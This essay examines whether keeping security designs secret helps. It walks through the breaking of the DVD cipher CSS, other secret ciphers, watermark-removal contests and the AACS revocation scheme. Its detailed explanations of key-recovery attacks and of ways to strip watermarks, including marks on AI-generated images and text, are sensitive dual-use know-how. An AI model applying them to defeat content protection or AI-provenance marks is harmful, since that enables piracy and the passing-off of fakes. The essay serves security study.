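All keys in CSS are 40 bits long. Each film file on a disc has a *title key*, which decrypts the picture data. The disc stores the title keys encrypted under a *disc key*, along with many copies of the disc key, each encrypted under a different *player key*. A licensed player holds one or a few player keys. It finds a copy of the disc key that it can decrypt, uses the disc key to decrypt the title key, and plays the film.

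The many copies were there so that the studios could revoke a leaked player key by leaving its copy off future discs. They did this to Xing's key, as Touretzky (2001) reported in *Declaration of David S. Touretzky in Support of Motion for Summary Judgement*, and players that relied on it could not play new films.

In *The Rise and Fall of DVD Encryption*, a student project at the University of Aarhus, Schurmann, Andersen and colleagues (2006) read the key area of several discs. They found only 32 different encrypted copies of the disc key on each, repeated twelve or thirteen times in no obvious order, although most accounts say there were about 400 player keys. If other discs are the same, many players shared each key, and withdrawing one would have locked out many honest owners.

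A player also has to check that it has decrypted the disc key correctly, so each disc carries the disc key encrypted *with itself*, which CSS analysts call the hash. The player decrypts the hash with the disc key it has just obtained, and if the result is that same key, the key is correct. This check needs no player key, so anyone can use it to test a guess at the disc key.

### The cipher

CSS is a stream cipher. It uses a key to generate a long series of random-looking bytes, called the keystream, and combines them with the film byte by byte.

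The keystream comes from two *shift registers*, each of which is a row of bits. At each step, the device combines the bits at a few fixed positions in a register to make a new bit, moves the row along by one place, drops the bit that falls off the end, and puts the new bit at the start. The new bit is also the output, so each register produces one byte every eight steps.

The smaller register in CSS has 17 bits. The first two bytes of the key fill 16 of them, and the remaining bit is always 1, because a register holding only zeros would produce only zeros. The larger register has 25 bits, of which the other three bytes of the key fill 24 and one is again fixed at 1. To make a byte of keystream, CSS takes one byte from each register and adds them. If the sum exceeds 255, it carries 1 into the next addition.

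Together the registers hold 40 unknown bits, so an attacker who had to guess all of them at once would face 2^40 possibilities, or about 1.1 trillion.

### Why guessing 16 bits is enough

Frank Stevenson, a Norwegian programmer who had never read any official documents on CSS, posted his first attack on 27 October. He summarised the week's work in *More on CSS* (Stevenson, 1999) and gave the full analysis on 8 November in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (Stevenson, 1999).

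The attack starts from six bytes of keystream. An attacker can obtain these wherever the unscrambled film data is predictable, since the difference between the scrambled and unscrambled data gives away the keystream. Films on DVD use MPEG, a public file format, which helps. Then:

1. Guess the 16 unknown bits of the smaller register. There are 65,536 possibilities.
2. Run the smaller register forward and write down the bytes it would produce.
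3. Subtract these from the first three bytes of keystream. Whatever is left must have come from the larger register. If the keystream byte is 200 and the smaller register gives 57, the larger one gave 143. If the keystream byte is 20, the larger one gave 219, because 57 and 219 make 276, which is 20 with a carry.
4. Read off the larger register's contents. Each bit that a register outputs also goes into its row, so the last 24 output bits are still sitting there in order. They fill 24 of the 25 places. Only one setting of the remaining bit is consistent with the fixed 1 at the start.
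5. Run both registers for three more bytes and compare the results with the other three known bytes of keystream. If they differ, the guess was wrong.

The attacker doesn't have to guess the larger register, so the 40-bit key provides only 16 bits of strength. A wrong guess passes the comparison by chance about once in 16.8 million times, so usually only one of the 65,536 candidates remains.

This weakness comes from simply adding the two registers' outputs, because addition is easy to reverse when one of the numbers is known. The registers would have been much harder to separate if, say, the contents of each had affected how the other moved.

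### From one key to all the others

CSS encrypts its keys somewhat more securely than its films. To encrypt a key, it generates five bytes of keystream and mixes them with the key's five bytes in two rounds using a substitution table. Stevenson found that someone who knows a key in both its plain and encrypted forms can try all 256 values of one keystream byte and calculate the other four from it. The attack on the registers then recovers the key used for the encryption from these five bytes.

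In CSS, a person with one working player key could decrypt a disc key, compare it with its other encrypted copies on the same disc, and calculate the other player keys. In a sound system, a disc key would reveal nothing about the player keys. Stevenson put the time for the calculation at five to ten minutes on an ordinary PC, in a post of 28 October that Hoy quotes. Lists of player keys soon appeared on the mailing list, so withdrawing Xing's key from new discs became pointless.

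An attacker needed about 40 extracted keys to compute the rest in HDCP, but only one in CSS. On 30 October, Stevenson showed how to attack CSS without any extracted keys, using only the hash, which is the disc key encrypted with itself. Because the key encrypts itself, its first two bytes are also the starting contents of the smaller register, so a single 16-bit guess supplies both. The attacker also guesses a byte from the middle of the mixing step. These 24 bits determine nearly everything else, through direct calculation or precomputed tables. One uncertain carry doubles the work to 2^25 steps, or about 34 million.

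On a 450 MHz Pentium III, a good home computer of the time, the attack took less than 18 seconds. It sometimes produces two or three possible disc keys, and trying them on the film shows which is right. Schurmann and colleagues rebuilt the attack in 2006 with much smaller tables and ran it in under two seconds on a 3 GHz machine. DVD software no longer had to contain a player key, so there was no key to revoke.

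### Forty bits by law, and a cipher that wasted them

Hoy defended the design by saying that the United States and many other industrialised countries prohibited the export of encryption with keys longer than 40 bits. DVD players were to be sold worldwide, so CSS used the longest key the law allowed. Hoy said this as a party to a lawsuit, in answer to experts who had criticised the design. But Stevenson gave the same reason for the key length, and added that the export rules were intended to make brute force possible.

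The export limit restricted CSS to 2^40 keys, and the designers' choices reduced the work of breaking it to 2^25 steps, a further drop by a factor of 2^15, or 32,768. If guessing a full key took as long as one of Stevenson's steps, searching all 2^40 keys on his computer would have taken nearly seven days instead of 18 seconds. The comparison is rough because the steps are not identical. Schurmann and colleagues estimated that by 2006 a single PC could do the full search in less than a day.

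The rules did not require this second weakness. They limited the length of the key, but the designer was still free to choose a cipher with no shortcut for breaking it. The cipher for the picture had to be fast enough to run in real time on a 1996 PC. But a player decrypts the disc key and title keys only when it starts to play a disc, so using a cipher a hundred times slower for those keys would have made no difference to the viewer. The mixing step could therefore have had far more than two rounds; DES, the American standard cipher at the time, has sixteen.

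Even a better 40-bit cipher would have gained the studios very little. Someone with one home computer could have found a disc key in about a week by testing every possible key against the hash. Another week's search would have found a player key, which would have unlocked every other disc on sale. Stevenson had heard by email that people had found disc keys by brute force before he published his shortcut.

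This is also the best argument for having kept CSS secret. If the law really limited the studios to keys that a patient amateur could guess, publishing the cipher in 1996 would have let the guessing begin at once. Because the cipher was secret, somebody had to reverse-engineer a player first. Nobody did for about three years, and in that time DVD became an established format.

### Would reviewers have caught it in 1996?

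If CSS had been published for comment, cryptographers would almost certainly have found its weakness. Stevenson needed only two days after the source code was posted, and he was working from a stranger's code. He called his program a "divide and conquer" attack, meaning that it breaks a cipher one part at a time, and Thomas Siegenthaler had published attacks of this kind on combined shift registers in 1985. HDCP shows that a published specification can go unexamined for a while, but cryptographers are very unlikely to have ignored a request for comments on a cipher meant to protect all of Hollywood's films.

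The designers may already have known about the weakness. Bogk wrote that at a conference in Berlin in 1999, before DeCSS came out, he met the Intel engineer who had designed the key management for DVD. By his account, the engineer told him that a 2^16 attack on the cipher existed and that the DVD consortium knew about it. Bogk was recalling the conversation after Stevenson had published an attack of exactly that size, and nobody else has confirmed his account. It is still plausible, because any professional who looked at two registers joined by an addition would have thought of attacking them separately.

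If the story is true, secrecy spared the designers from having to answer for the flaw. Bogk went too far in concluding that the consortium had lied to the film industry, at least in Time Warner's case. The company's lawyer wrote that technical measures "will always be subject to defeat" and that laws and licences had to provide the remaining protection.

The cryptographer David Wagner had called CSS extremely poorly designed. Hoy complained in court that Wagner had never reported any weakness to the licensing body, which "would welcome such research". It is hard to see how Wagner could have done the research, since the body had not published the cipher and its licence forbade licensees from analysing it.

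Wagner added that even a properly designed CSS would have remained easy to get around, since a software player cannot keep secrets from a determined owner. Hoy quoted this because he thought it helped his case. Doctorow's view is similar, but CSS only partly supports it. The first failure was indeed a key extracted from a player, and the planned remedy was to revoke such keys. The bad cipher made revocation useless, but with a good one the licensing body might have gone on revoking keys for years.

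### After the break

The players already in people's homes had no way to change the cipher, as DVD and Beyond noted, so nobody could repair CSS. Manufacturers postponed DVD-Audio, a music format, while the industry looked for better copy protection.

The information was also hard to withdraw once it was public. Judges in California and New York issued preliminary injunctions in January 2000. In September 2001, Touretzky searched for the name of one decryption package and found that, of the first eighteen websites, nine had a usable copy and eight more linked to one. By then, two MIT students had written the decryption in seven lines of code.

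As with HDCP, breaking CSS affected copying less than one might expect, because even before DeCSS, programs could capture the picture frame by frame from a licensed player. But no one had built a player without a licence. Now anyone could, and students in France and Sweden did. Bogk thought the industry's real fear had been unlicensed players, because it made manufacturers obey the rules on region codes and analog copy protection by threatening to withdraw a key.

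### Three secret ciphers outside film

Stevenson called CSS "yet another testament" to the failure of security through obscurity. CSS alone isn't enough evidence for that conclusion, because its key was only 40 bits long. But other industries have also relied on secret ciphers, and the failures of those ciphers can't be blamed on such a short key.

A5/1 encrypts calls between a mobile phone and the network in GSM, the dominant phone system of the 1990s. Its designers finished it around 1987. An outline leaked in 1994, and Marc Briceno recovered the exact design from a phone in 1999. In *Real Time Cryptanalysis of A5/1 on a PC*, Biryukov, Shamir and Wagner (2000) did a very large one-time calculation, after which they could find the key to a call in about a second, using the keystream from two minutes of conversation.

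The Mifare Classic is a contactless card for buses and office doors, on sale since the mid-1990s. Nohl, Evans and colleagues dissolved the plastic, photographed the chip layer by layer under a microscope and reconstructed the cipher from its logic gates (*Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, 2008). Garcia and colleagues worked out the rest of the system and could recover a key in less than a second after one or two exchanges with a genuine card reader (*Dismantling MIFARE Classic*, 2008).

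TETRA is a 1995 radio system for police forces, emergency services and industry. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All Cops Are Broadcasting*, extracted its ciphers from the software of a Motorola radio. One of them, TEA1, accepts an 80-bit key but reduces it to 32 bits, so a home computer can try every possible key in minutes. ETSI, the standards body responsible, said that export controls had determined the cipher's strength.

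| Cipher | Years secret | How the design came out | Key length | Work needed to find a key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSS | 3 | from a software player | 40 bits | 2^25 steps, 18 seconds |
| A5/1 | about 12 | from a phone | 64 bits | about a second, after one large preparation |
| Mifare Classic | about 13 | from photographs of the chip | 48 bits | less than a second |
| TEA1 | about 28 | from a radio's software | 80 bits | 2^32 keys, minutes |

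The attack times aren't directly comparable, because the attackers used different computers and started with different information. But every cipher was much weaker than its key length suggested. Reverse engineers recovered all four designs from products that anyone could buy, even where an earlier leak had revealed the outline.

The secrets lasted much longer outside film, which did not clearly benefit the people who relied on them. Cities kept issuing Mifare cards and police forces kept buying radios, so replacement became more expensive each year. Meanwhile, any intelligence service that had taken a radio apart could have listened in without telling anyone. TETRA also caused a kind of harm that CSS did not. CSS licensees knew they were getting 40 bits, but TEA1 buyers saw an 80-bit key and could not find out that most of it added no security.

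### Streaming locks

Most viewers now get films over the internet, protected by systems such as Google's Widevine and Microsoft's PlayReady. In *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit* (2022), Patat, Sabt and Fouque studied Widevine's closed design on Android phones. They mapped its system of keys and recovered the root key from the software-only version. This was key extraction, as with the Xing player. They did not report breaking the underlying ciphers, which are standard and published, and their result did not extend to the stronger version, which keeps its keys in protected hardware.

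*WideLeak* (2022), a companion study by the same researchers, tested how streaming apps used Widevine. Most of the apps followed weak practices, for instance in how they handled old phones, and the researchers could recover films from many of them. A streaming company can correct such mistakes on its own servers by refusing an outdated phone or sending it a lower-quality picture. The makers of CSS had no comparable way to fix discs that had already been made. Secrecy is therefore less risky for streaming copy protection, because it mainly hides the implementation, which the owner can change after a leak.

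### The designs nobody opened

These cases can't show how often secret designs fail. A secret cipher is publicly documented only after someone has extracted it, and analysts tend to choose popular products that are cheap to buy, and perhaps ones that already look weak. If they find no flaws, they have less to publish. There are presumably some secret designs that nobody has seriously tried to analyze, and there is no way to tell whether those are strong.

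TETRA provides an example of the missing cases, secret designs in which analysis found no weakness. The radio's software contained several secret ciphers, and Meijer and colleagues analysed others besides TEA1, the one that failed. They found no weakness in TEA2, the cipher reserved for European police and emergency services, which had stayed secret for as long as TEA1 under the same standards body. If TEA2 had been the only cipher in the radio, its design might have drawn far less attention.

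## What public contests showed about hidden watermarks

To have outsiders test a design without revealing it, a company can hold a contest, handing out samples and offering a prize to anyone who defeats the design. Unlike reverse engineering, a contest produces a count of failed attempts. But the sponsor decides what entrants know, how long they have and what counts as success. The best-documented contests tested watermarks, first on music and later on AI-generated pictures.

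### Embedder and detector

A record company marks a song with an *embedder*, which makes small changes to it according to a secret pattern. *Statement Regarding the SDMI Challenge*, by a Princeton-led team of researchers, explains that a *detector* in each player or recorder looks for that pattern, and that a device that finds it may refuse to make a copy.

A device can detect a watermark that nobody hears. Suppose the numbers that make up a digital song typically vary by about 100 units, and the embedder raises or lowers each one by 3, following a secret list of pluses and minuses. Without the list, these changes look like faint noise. The detector multiplies each number by plus or minus one according to the same list and adds up the results. Over a million numbers, or about 23 seconds of sound at CD quality, the music's own ups and downs mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 100,000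 in either direction. The mark adds 3 every time, or 3 million in total, so it stands out clearly.

People's older recordings carry no mark, so devices have to play unmarked music. Anyone who removes the mark therefore turns a restricted song into an unrestricted one.

The detector is the weak point because it has to be in every device. An owner can open a device and read the pattern, and since all devices must recognise the same mark, doing this once compromises all the music that carries it. An owner can also use the detector, without opening it, to test attempts to remove the mark. In 1997 Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz described a systematic way of doing this, the *sensitivity attack*. The attacker alters a song until the detector only just finds the mark, then makes further small changes one at a time. Whenever a change flips the detector's answer, the attacker learns something about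 the pattern.

### The SDMI challenge of 2000

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music companies, wanted portable players to reject marked songs that someone had compressed, as people did to share music online. From 15 September to 8 October 2000, it held a contest inviting the public to attack six candidate technologies. It offered $10,000 for each technology, according to BetaNews' *SDMI Denies Hackers Trumped Security* (2000).

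Four of the six technologies in the SDMI contest were watermarks. For each, entrants received a song without the mark, the same song with it, and a different song with it. They had to make the mark in that last song undetectable without spoiling the sound. SDMI gave them no documentation and no tools for embedding or detecting the marks, but they could submit a file to an automated test, called an oracle, that reported whether the attempt had worked.

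*Reading Between the Lines*, by Craver, McGregor and colleagues, describes how a team from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto compared two versions of the same song, because any difference between them had to come from the watermarking process.

| Technology | What the team inferred | What the team claimed |
|---|---|---|
| A, watermark | faint echoes whose delays follow a repeating pattern | the oracle accepted its altered clip |
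| B, watermark | narrow gaps at certain pitches | the oracle accepted its altered clips |
| C, watermark | short bursts of sound near one pitch | the oracle accepted its clips, and they passed a later listening test |
| D, check that a song belongs to its album | 16 bits of data, repeated five times | analysis incomplete, because the oracle never worked |
| E, a stronger version of D | nothing, because SDMI supplied no music | no attempt |
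| F, watermark | nothing reported; a distortion adapted from the study of A was enough | the oracle accepted its altered clips |

The team defeated technology A before they understood it, by measuring how the mark had changed the first song and reversing that change in the other. They later worked out the echoes and searched for patents on the idea. They found that the design SDMI had withheld from contestants was already public, in a patent awarded to Aris, a company that was by then part of Verance.

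Technology D adds a burst of very quiet sound to each CD, which a player compares with the disc's table of contents. The burst has room for 80 bits, but only 16 of them are distinct, so there are at most 65,536 possible bursts. The team calculated that all of them would fit on a single CD. This holds only if the burst contains no other hidden data, which the team could not check without a working oracle.

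### What counted as a break

SDMI received 447 submissions. According to Stereophile's *SDMI Evaluating Hundreds of Submitted Hacks*, a successful entry had to defeat the technology, leave the music intact and be repeatable. By November, three of the four watermarks remained in the contest. The official report, as quoted by Linux Today, acknowledged that entries had passed the oracle test for all three, but found that two systems had survived the listening and repeatability tests. The listening test for Verance's watermark was close, with a two-to-one vote against the attack, according to *SDMI* (2000), a blog post quoting the magazine Salon.

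SDMI's final count was lower still. HITS Daily Double's *SDMI Awards Computer Hackers* reported that two submissions had succeeded, both against the same technology, and that all five technologies under consideration remained candidates. eWeek's *Sound Hack?* contrasted this with the claim by several groups, including Felten's, that they had defeated four of the six.

Much of the gap comes from a second round that the Princeton team declined to enter. Entrants received more marked songs but no oracle, had to submit technical details of their method, and could collect a share of the prize only by signing a confidentiality agreement. The team told The Register, in *Uni team claims SDMI cracked, and ‘inherently vulnerable’*, that this was unscientific and would teach them nothing. SDMI could therefore say that nobody had repeated the team's attacks under its rules, although those rules were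 part of the reason.

The argument about sound quality is harder to settle. The team believed, but didn't prove, that some of their changes did no more damage than the watermarks themselves, and that they could reduce the damage further with more marked music. But SDMI asked whether an attack finished in three weeks satisfied expert listeners. A pirate would have had years to improve the attack, and customers who already accepted compressed music.

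The contest also made the attack harder than it would be in practice. Craver and colleagues noted that in all six cases, SDMI gave entrants less information than a copyright infringer would have. A player that rejects compressed music probably checks for a second, fragile mark that compression damages. A pirate could repair this mark and leave the main one alone, but the oracle did not accept that solution.

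### Threats, a lawsuit and papers that did not appear

The team had refused the prize so that they could publish, and planned to present their paper at a workshop in Pittsburgh in April 2001. On 9 April Matthew Oppenheim, secretary of the SDMI Foundation, wrote to Felten that Verance's watermark was already in commercial use, that the contest's click-through agreement did not allow disclosure, and that publication could expose the team to legal action under the DMCA. He asked them to withdraw the paper and make sure the workshop's copies were destroyed. Copies of the letter went to officials at Princeton and to the commanding officer of the Naval Research Laboratory, where the workshop's chairman worked.

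On 26 April Felten (2001) told the workshop that the team would not present the paper, because litigation is "costly, time-consuming, and uncertain" whoever is right. The threat did not keep the work secret, because an anonymous source had already leaked the letter and the paper.

The recording industry then denied having threatened anyone, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's account on the mailing list Politech. The foundation sued on the team's behalf, together with the technologists' association USENIX, and asked a court to declare that they had a right to publish. The industry responded by promising not to sue over a presentation at the USENIX Security conference, where the paper appeared that August. A federal court in New Jersey dismissed the case in November, as recorded in EFF's *Felten v RIAA*. The team did not appeal, and EFF (2002) treated the industry's assurances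 as a success. But the team did not get the declaration, so later researchers had only those assurances to rely on.

Niels Ferguson withheld his findings on HDCP without first receiving a warning letter. In a declaration for the lawsuit, Ferguson (2001) said that he had done all his work in Amsterdam but could still face arrest on a visit to the United States if he published it. The public lost little, because Crosby and colleagues published an analysis of HDCP within months.

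Felten later described a case in which silence did more harm. Students in his lab discovered the Sony rootkit, hidden copy-protection software that music CDs installed on buyers' computers, before it became public in 2005. According to Techdirt's *DMCA As Censorship* (2013), the lab didn't act on the discovery because it feared the DMCA. Such cases make content locks look stronger than they are, because some breaks go unpublished. No one can say how many, since researchers who withhold a result usually don't disclose why.

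American law now gives researchers somewhat more protection. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exceptions to the DMCA's ban on circumvention, and the October 2024 set allows good-faith security research on computer programs until October 2027. That exception might not have helped the SDMI team, who were studying recorded music, and it does not lift the separate ban on distributing circumvention tools. In the same round the Librarian refused an exception for research on bias and other faults in generative AI.

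### BOWS: the same watermark before and after disclosure

Academics in the European research network ECRYPT, who had no product to defend, ran the contest Break Our Watermarking System (BOWS) to learn how hard the watermark was to break and to find new attacks. From 15 December 2005, entrants could download three watermarked greyscale pictures, again without any information about the design. An online detector showed whether the watermark was still there and how much they had altered the picture.

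The organisers measured damage on a decibel scale, where a higher number means a smaller change, and required a score above 30 decibels. Changing every pixel's brightness by 8 steps out of 255 gives almost exactly 30 decibels. A score of 60 decibels is equivalent to changing one pixel in fifteen by a single step.

Scott Craver, who had worked on the SDMI paper, won with two colleagues, Atakli and Yu. *How we broke the BOWS watermark* (Craver, Atakli and Yu, 2007) explains that they reverse-engineered the mark before seriously attacking it. They used the detector's outputs to identify the mathematical transform the designers had used, the frequency band that held the mark, and an error in the detector that they could exploit.

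The prize phase ended on 15 March 2006. The organisers then named the algorithm, which Matt Miller and colleagues had already published, and kept the detector online for three more months. So entrants attacked the same three pictures before and after the disclosure.

*Lessons from the BOWS Contest* (Westfeld, 2006) describes its author's results in both phases of the contest. Just before the watermark's design was disclosed, his best method scored between about 32 and 36 decibels on the three pictures. By the end of the second phase, he had reached between 57 and 61 decibels with a sensitivity attack. In the best case, he altered 14,092 of 262,144 pixels, nearly all of them by one step.

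Westfeld did not think this showed that hiding the design had helped, although it looks like strong evidence. He wrote that knowing the algorithm had saved him some dead ends, but that he could have reached the same quality without it. His account is credible because he had located the mark's frequencies before the disclosure, and the published algorithm confirmed them. But he had also wrongly suspected a different type of watermark, which shows how secrecy can cause delay.

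Access to the detector probably mattered more. Westfeld's final results took about 100,000 queries per picture. At first the organisers allowed each internet address 40 queries a day, so one picture would have taken nearly seven years. They raised the limit to 5,000 in January and later lowered it to 3,000, at which rate one picture would take about a month.

### Erasing the Invisible

In 2024, a contest at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, varied what attackers knew. The contest, "Erasing the Invisible", used the kind of watermark that AI companies use to identify pictures made by their models. Such a mark lets someone check where a picture came from, but it doesn't make a player refuse to show it. Entries were open from 18 July to 31 October, according to NeurIPS's *Erasing the Invisible*.

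Entrants in the "black-box" track knew nothing about the watermarking method, while those in the "beige-box" track knew the method but not its settings. Each track had 300 pictures, and entrants could check their results up to five times a day. The organisers scored how many marks remained detectable and how much the pictures had degraded. They set the detector to wrongly flag one unmarked picture in a thousand.

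Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025), in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, won both tracks and give the leading scores:

| Place | Method hidden: team | Marks still detected | Method known: team | Marks still detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MBZUAI | 4.3% | MBZUAI | 3.7% |
| 2 | SHARIF | 6.3% | SONY | 5.0% |
| 3 | UFL | 8.7% | SHARIF | 12.7% |

For the winners, the difference was 13 surviving marks against 11. Their pictures lost slightly less quality in the black-box track, so their combined score was better when they did not know the method. SHARIF removed more marks in the black-box track than in the other. *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”*, by the contest's organisers Ding, An and colleagues, reports that the top five teams removed the marks from at least 89 percent of the pictures on average in both tracks. The contest drew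 298 teams and 2,722 submissions.

Factors other than what the teams knew about the watermarks could have affected the comparison. The beige-box track used two known methods, while the black-box pictures seem to have carried a different mix, which may have been easier to remove. The black-box track also had a larger first prize, $3,200 against $1,200, which could have drawn more effort. Teams could also leave more marks detectable in exchange for better picture quality. At one stage the winners had only 2.3 percent of marks left in the beige-box track, but they accepted more to improve the pictures.

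Even so, the black-box scores were not clearly worse, which they should have been if secrecy gave much protection. One likely reason is that most watermarking methods are published, so attackers who don't know which one was used have only a short list to consider. General-purpose attacks also work against several methods at once. A completely new, unpublished design might hold up better.

### Broken Arrows and the missing key

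Publication is a bigger problem for newer watermarks because many of them have no separate key. In older schemes, the embedder and detector follow a public procedure, and the secret is a list of numbers that the owner can change. In many recent ones, one neural network learns to add the mark and another to find it, so the trained networks are both the design and the secret. An owner who followed Kerckhoffs's principle and published the design would also reveal the secret.

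Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, measured how much this matters. They compared two modern watermarks, Videoseal and TrustMark, with Broken Arrows, a keyed scheme from 2008. They marked 200 photographs with each, adjusted all three marks to the same strength of 42 decibels, and set the detectors to allow one false alarm in a million. They then tested attackers with four levels of knowledge:

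- Attackers who had full access to the detector could erase the modern marks with changes of nearly 60 decibels, much smaller than the marks themselves. With Broken Arrows the same success took changes of around 40 decibels, even though the researchers had also handed over its key.
- Attackers who could only ask the detector yes-or-no questions, 2,000 times per picture, also did far better against the modern marks. The gap was nearly 15 decibels.
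- Attackers who had no detector, only a stand-in for judging their progress, found Broken Arrows the hardest to erase if they wanted to keep the damage small. If they accepted more damage, Videoseal held up better.
- Attackers who worked blind had to damage the picture noticeably, to 30 decibels or below, whichever scheme they faced. Videoseal came out marginally ahead.

So a modern watermark resists attack about as well as the older one when attackers can't use its detector, and much less well when they can. Secrecy protects these schemes only because their designers made them depend on it. The test was fairly narrow. It left out cropping and rotation, which modern schemes usually handle, and it covered only whether a mark was present, although Videoseal and TrustMark can also carry a message.

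### Watermarks in commercial AI

Google's SynthID is probably the most widely used invisible watermark. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames, and that only trusted testers could use its verification service. The paper discusses threats to the watermark in detail, but Google has not released the detection code.

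Google has since widened access to the detector by letting people ask its chatbot Gemini whether a picture carries the mark. *MarkNull* (2026) used this to test SynthID on 20 pictures and reported that the watermark withstood one attack but failed badly against more advanced ones. Twenty pictures from a single Google model are too few for a reliable failure rate, and a chatbot is an imperfect measuring tool. But if others can repeat the result, it shows that the watermark can be removed without the code.

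A developer using the name Aloshdenny had made a weaker claim in April 2026. He said that he had reverse-engineered SynthID, but he praised the design and admitted that he could only keep the detector from giving an answer. Punto Informatico's *Il watermark AI di Google è stato violato?* reported Google's denial that his tool could systematically remove the mark, and largely sided with Google because the mark was still in the picture. Under SDMI's rules, though, an attack succeeded if it made the mark undetectable, and a detector that gives no answer would be enough for someone passing off a fake photograph.

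The invisible mark has also become more important. In August 2026, Google began letting users remove the visible label from AI pictures while keeping the invisible SynthID watermark (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*).

The same month, Anthropic announced invisible watermarks for the output of its model Claude, and removal tools appeared within days. One had more than 4,500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026). Nobody could confirm that the tools worked, because Anthropic had not released its detection method. Many only strip hidden characters and attached data, and one developer admitted that his could not yet remove the mark in Claude's choice of words. Secrecy does seem to slow attackers here, since they can't tell whether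 they have succeeded, but it also keeps everyone else from checking how robust the mark is.

That may not last. In a blog post, *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, the software engineer Goedecke (2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act requires AI output to be detectable as such. He expects that companies will eventually have to offer everyone in the EU a free checking service. Companies could limit the number of queries, which a record company could not do with a detector inside a player, but five checks a day were enough for the winners at NeurIPS.

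### Surviving a contest

For the first six weeks of BOWS, nobody removed the mark from all three pictures at the required quality. If the organisers had closed the contest then, after twice as long as SDMI allowed, they could truthfully have announced that their watermark was unbroken. Within five months, Westfeld was removing it with barely noticeable changes.

The number of failed entries is also weak evidence of security. Don Marti, an editor at *Linux Journal*, had called for a boycott of the SDMI challenge, and one of the strongest teams refused to enter its final round. The other 445 submissions may have come from people who knew little about signal processing. Similarly, when AI companies offer bug bounties for attacks on their models, a month with few reports may mean only that capable people were working on other things.

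A successful attack is evidence of a weakness regardless of who took part. Once someone has removed a mark and published the method, others can repeat it, and the sponsor can dispute the sound quality but not the detector's result. But a contest often doesn't show whether the fault lies in the design or in one detector. Craver's team won BOWS partly by exploiting a detector error that its makers might have been able to fix without changing the watermark.

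## What happened to AACS, a published system, in use

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), the copy protection on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, is the fairest test of Kerckhoffs's principle among the systems used to protect films. CSS relied on a secret cipher with a 40-bit key, and the designers of HDCP published a handshake they had invented themselves. The companies behind AACS published their specification, chose a cipher that cryptographers had already studied for years, and took their method of revoking players from an academic paper. Even so, attackers were decrypting films within nine months of the first disc's release, without having to break the cipher.

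The licensing body, AACS LA, lists "content encryption based on a published cryptographic algorithm" first among its design criteria. The algorithm is AES, a US government standard since 2001, and AACS uses it with 128-bit keys. A computer that could try every CSS key in one second would need about ten billion billion years to try every AES key.

*A Security Analysis of Some Physical Content Distribution Systems* (Sui, 2008) counts nearly 550 pages of AACS specifications in seven documents. A few details stayed secret. The Electronic Frontier Foundation listed two of them in a 2007 talk, whose slides are on the website of the CCC, a German hackers' association: the algorithm for tracing leaks, and how hardware players read an extra value called key conversion data. PC drives don't read this value, so keys stolen from a living-room player won't work in a program on a PC.

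### From a player's keys to the film

The chain from device keys to media key to title key also includes two intermediate keys. The player computes a *processing key* from its device keys and uses it to decrypt one entry in the disc's media key block, which gives the media key. It then combines the media key with the disc's volume identifier using a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. The result is the *volume unique key*, which decrypts the title key.

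A stolen key unlocks more content the earlier it comes in the chain. Princeton CITP explained in February 2007 that a title key works for a single film, while a player's device keys work for every disc the player can play. A processing key works for any disc whose media key block has an entry for it.

### Revoking one player in eight

AACS LA can't assume that a player has an internet connection, so a player sold in 2006 may keep the same keys for life. The disc has to exclude revoked players, so AACS LA needs a media key block that lets every player except the revoked ones compute the media key.

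Sui describes two simple methods that don't work on a large scale. AACS LA could give each player its own key and encrypt the media key separately for each, but a disc for a million players would need a million entries. Or it could create a key for every possible group of players and give each player the keys for every group it belongs to. A disc would then need only one entry, but each player would have to store 128 keys if there were eight players, and more than 500 billion if there were forty.

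The AACS designers adopted the subset difference method, a compromise described in *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001). The method arranges players in nested blocks. With eight players, the pairs are 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, the halves are 1–4 and 5–8, and the largest block is all eight. A group gets a key only if it consists of everyone in one block except a smaller block inside it. These group keys are the processing keys.

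- To revoke player 3, AACS LA encrypts the media key once, under the key for "all but 3".
- To revoke players 3 and 6, it encrypts the media key twice. The key for "left half but 3" reaches players 1, 2 and 4, and the key for "right half but 6" reaches players 5, 7 and 8.
- To revoke players 1, 5 and 6, two encryptions are still enough, because 5 and 6 are a pair. The groups are "left half but 1" and "right half but 5 and 6".

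Revoking *r* players takes at most 2*r* − 1 encryptions, however many players there are. Naor and colleagues put the average at 1.38 encryptions per revoked player, and AACS LA puts it at 1.28. Each encryption adds a 21-byte entry, so revoking 100,000 players would need at most about 4.2 megabytes, a tiny fraction of a 25-gigabyte disc.

The method also has to limit how many keys a player stores. Each player belongs to 17 groups when there are eight players, but would belong to more than eight billion groups if there were two billion, and its keys would fill over 100 gigabytes. Naor and colleagues solved this by letting players compute most keys from a few starting values.

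Some groups contain every player except those in one block. From the starting value for "all but the right half", a player can compute the value for "all but 5 and 6", and from that the value for "all but 6". Each step uses a one-way function, so nobody can reverse it. Player 3 gets the starting values for "all but the right half", "all but 1 and 2" and "all but 4". From these three it can compute the key to every such group that includes it. It can't compute the key for "all but 3", because that key can't be derived from any of its starting values. Player 3 also needs two values for groups within the left half, one for its own pair, and one key for discs that revoke nobody, so it stores seven values instead of 17.

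In a system of *N* players, each player stores ½(log₂ *N*)² + ½ log₂ *N* + 1 values. With two billion players (2³¹), that is 497 values, or about 8 kilobytes. Real AACS players store 253 device keys, which fits a tree of 2²² players, or about four million. Sui could not confirm the size of the tree, but a reader of Princeton CITP's blog suggested that AACS LA had divided two billion possible players into 512 separate trees of this size.

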